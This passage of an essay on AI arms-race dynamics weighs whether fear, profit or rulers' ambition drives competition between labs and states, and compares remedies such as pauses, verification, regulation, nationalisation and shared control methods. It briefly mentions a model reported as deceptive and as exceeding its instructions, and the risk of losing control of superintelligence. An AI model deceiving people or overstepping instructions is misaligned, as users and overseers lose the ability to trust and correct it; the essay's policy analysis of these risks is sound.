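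As far as anyone has reported, neither decision depended on an agreement with rivals. So a leading company can hold back alone, at least for some weeks or over one model. This counts against the claim that every pause is fatal, but the rivalry view doesn't require that claim. Jervis thought that states able to survive a first attack could risk waiting, and a company as large as OpenAI can survive a missed release. But OpenAI didn't want to keep holding back alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff earlier in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

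The decisions may also have been good business. Few customers want to pay for software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. And by September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so it had another use for any machines that weren't training models. I don't think this fully explains the decisions, because OpenAI could have blamed a delay on capacity without saying publicly that its model was deceptive.

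The US government had intervened more forcefully in June. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. Export controls are meant to keep useful technology away from foreign rivals, so using them fits a rivalry between states. Anthropic must also have lost sales, which is inconsistent with the idea that Washington simply does what is profitable for American companies. But officials may also have picked export controls because they were the quickest legal power available.

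The episode also shows that the government has the means to slow all the companies down but has chosen not to. The companies sometimes obscure this when they say that no company can slow down without help.

Some statements by American leaders support the view that rulers want to dominate. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated goal of "global AI dominance". A government that meant this literally would be in a deadlock with China, and no agreement between equals would satisfy it. But public boasts are weak evidence of what a government would accept in private. The Song and Liao courts each told their own people that their treaty was a triumph, and they kept it for over a century.

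### How the remedies differ

If fear keeps the race going, the rivals need an agreement that each can check. Activity inside a data centre is much easier to hide than a new city wall, and Rendall and colleagues ask whether states would ever accept the monitoring needed to detect it. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware, so inspecting the largest data centres might work for only a limited time.

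On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards for all developers in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It left open where the threshold should be, which is what rivals are most likely to argue about.

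Other proposals rely less on trust. Some researchers want to develop the kinds of AI that help defenders more than attackers. Mozi also relied on defence when he backed his appeal to the king of Chu by posting followers on the walls of Song. It is still unclear whether anyone can make superintelligence favour defenders.

If profit drives the race, domestic law matters more than a treaty. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory safety rules for only the few laboratories building the most capable systems. Such rules would bind all the leading American companies at once, which would help whether they were racing out of fear of each other or for money. But the rules wouldn't change who owns the companies or what investors expect, so the companies would still have a reason to weaken them later.

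Changing the ownership would deal with that, but it could make other problems worse. Breaking up the largest companies would create more competitors, which Roussel and colleagues expect would make a pause rational in fewer circumstances. Nationalising the companies would remove the shareholders but leave the foreign rival. The Ptolemies had no shareholders, and they still took part in a naval arms race.

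It would also put a very powerful technology in the hands of whoever ran the government, which would be a serious mistake if ambitious rulers cause arms races. The same objection applies to an international monopoly on advanced AI, which some people have proposed on the model of the 1946 plans to put atomic energy under a single authority. A monopoly would end the competition, but the outcome would then depend on who controlled it and how anyone could remove them.

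In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that the United States should race to stay ahead, spend part of its lead on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might go to war first, and that an American monopoly could serve a dictator at home. Carthage's experience with Rome suggests that China would also have no way to make a victorious United States keep the agreement.

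Those who worry most about concentrated power want to change who makes the decisions. Kemp would have citizens' juries decide. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI for shelving its model but thought a private company shouldn't make that decision. Lehane, arguing for regulation, makes the related point that laboratories now largely set their own rules and that public standards would reduce their power. Such standards would do that, but they would also increase the government's power. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company has reason to want courts and legislators to limit the officials who enforce the rules.

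Rendall and colleagues also recommend that countries share their methods for keeping AI under control with their rivals. This advice doesn't depend on knowing what causes an arms race, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

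However, making the race safer also makes racing more attractive. If shared methods cut the risk of losing control from 15 per cent to 5, the first threshold in the top row of the table rises from 1.6 to 2.9 under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues. Two states that put *C* at 2 could have paused together before, but now both would race, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster.
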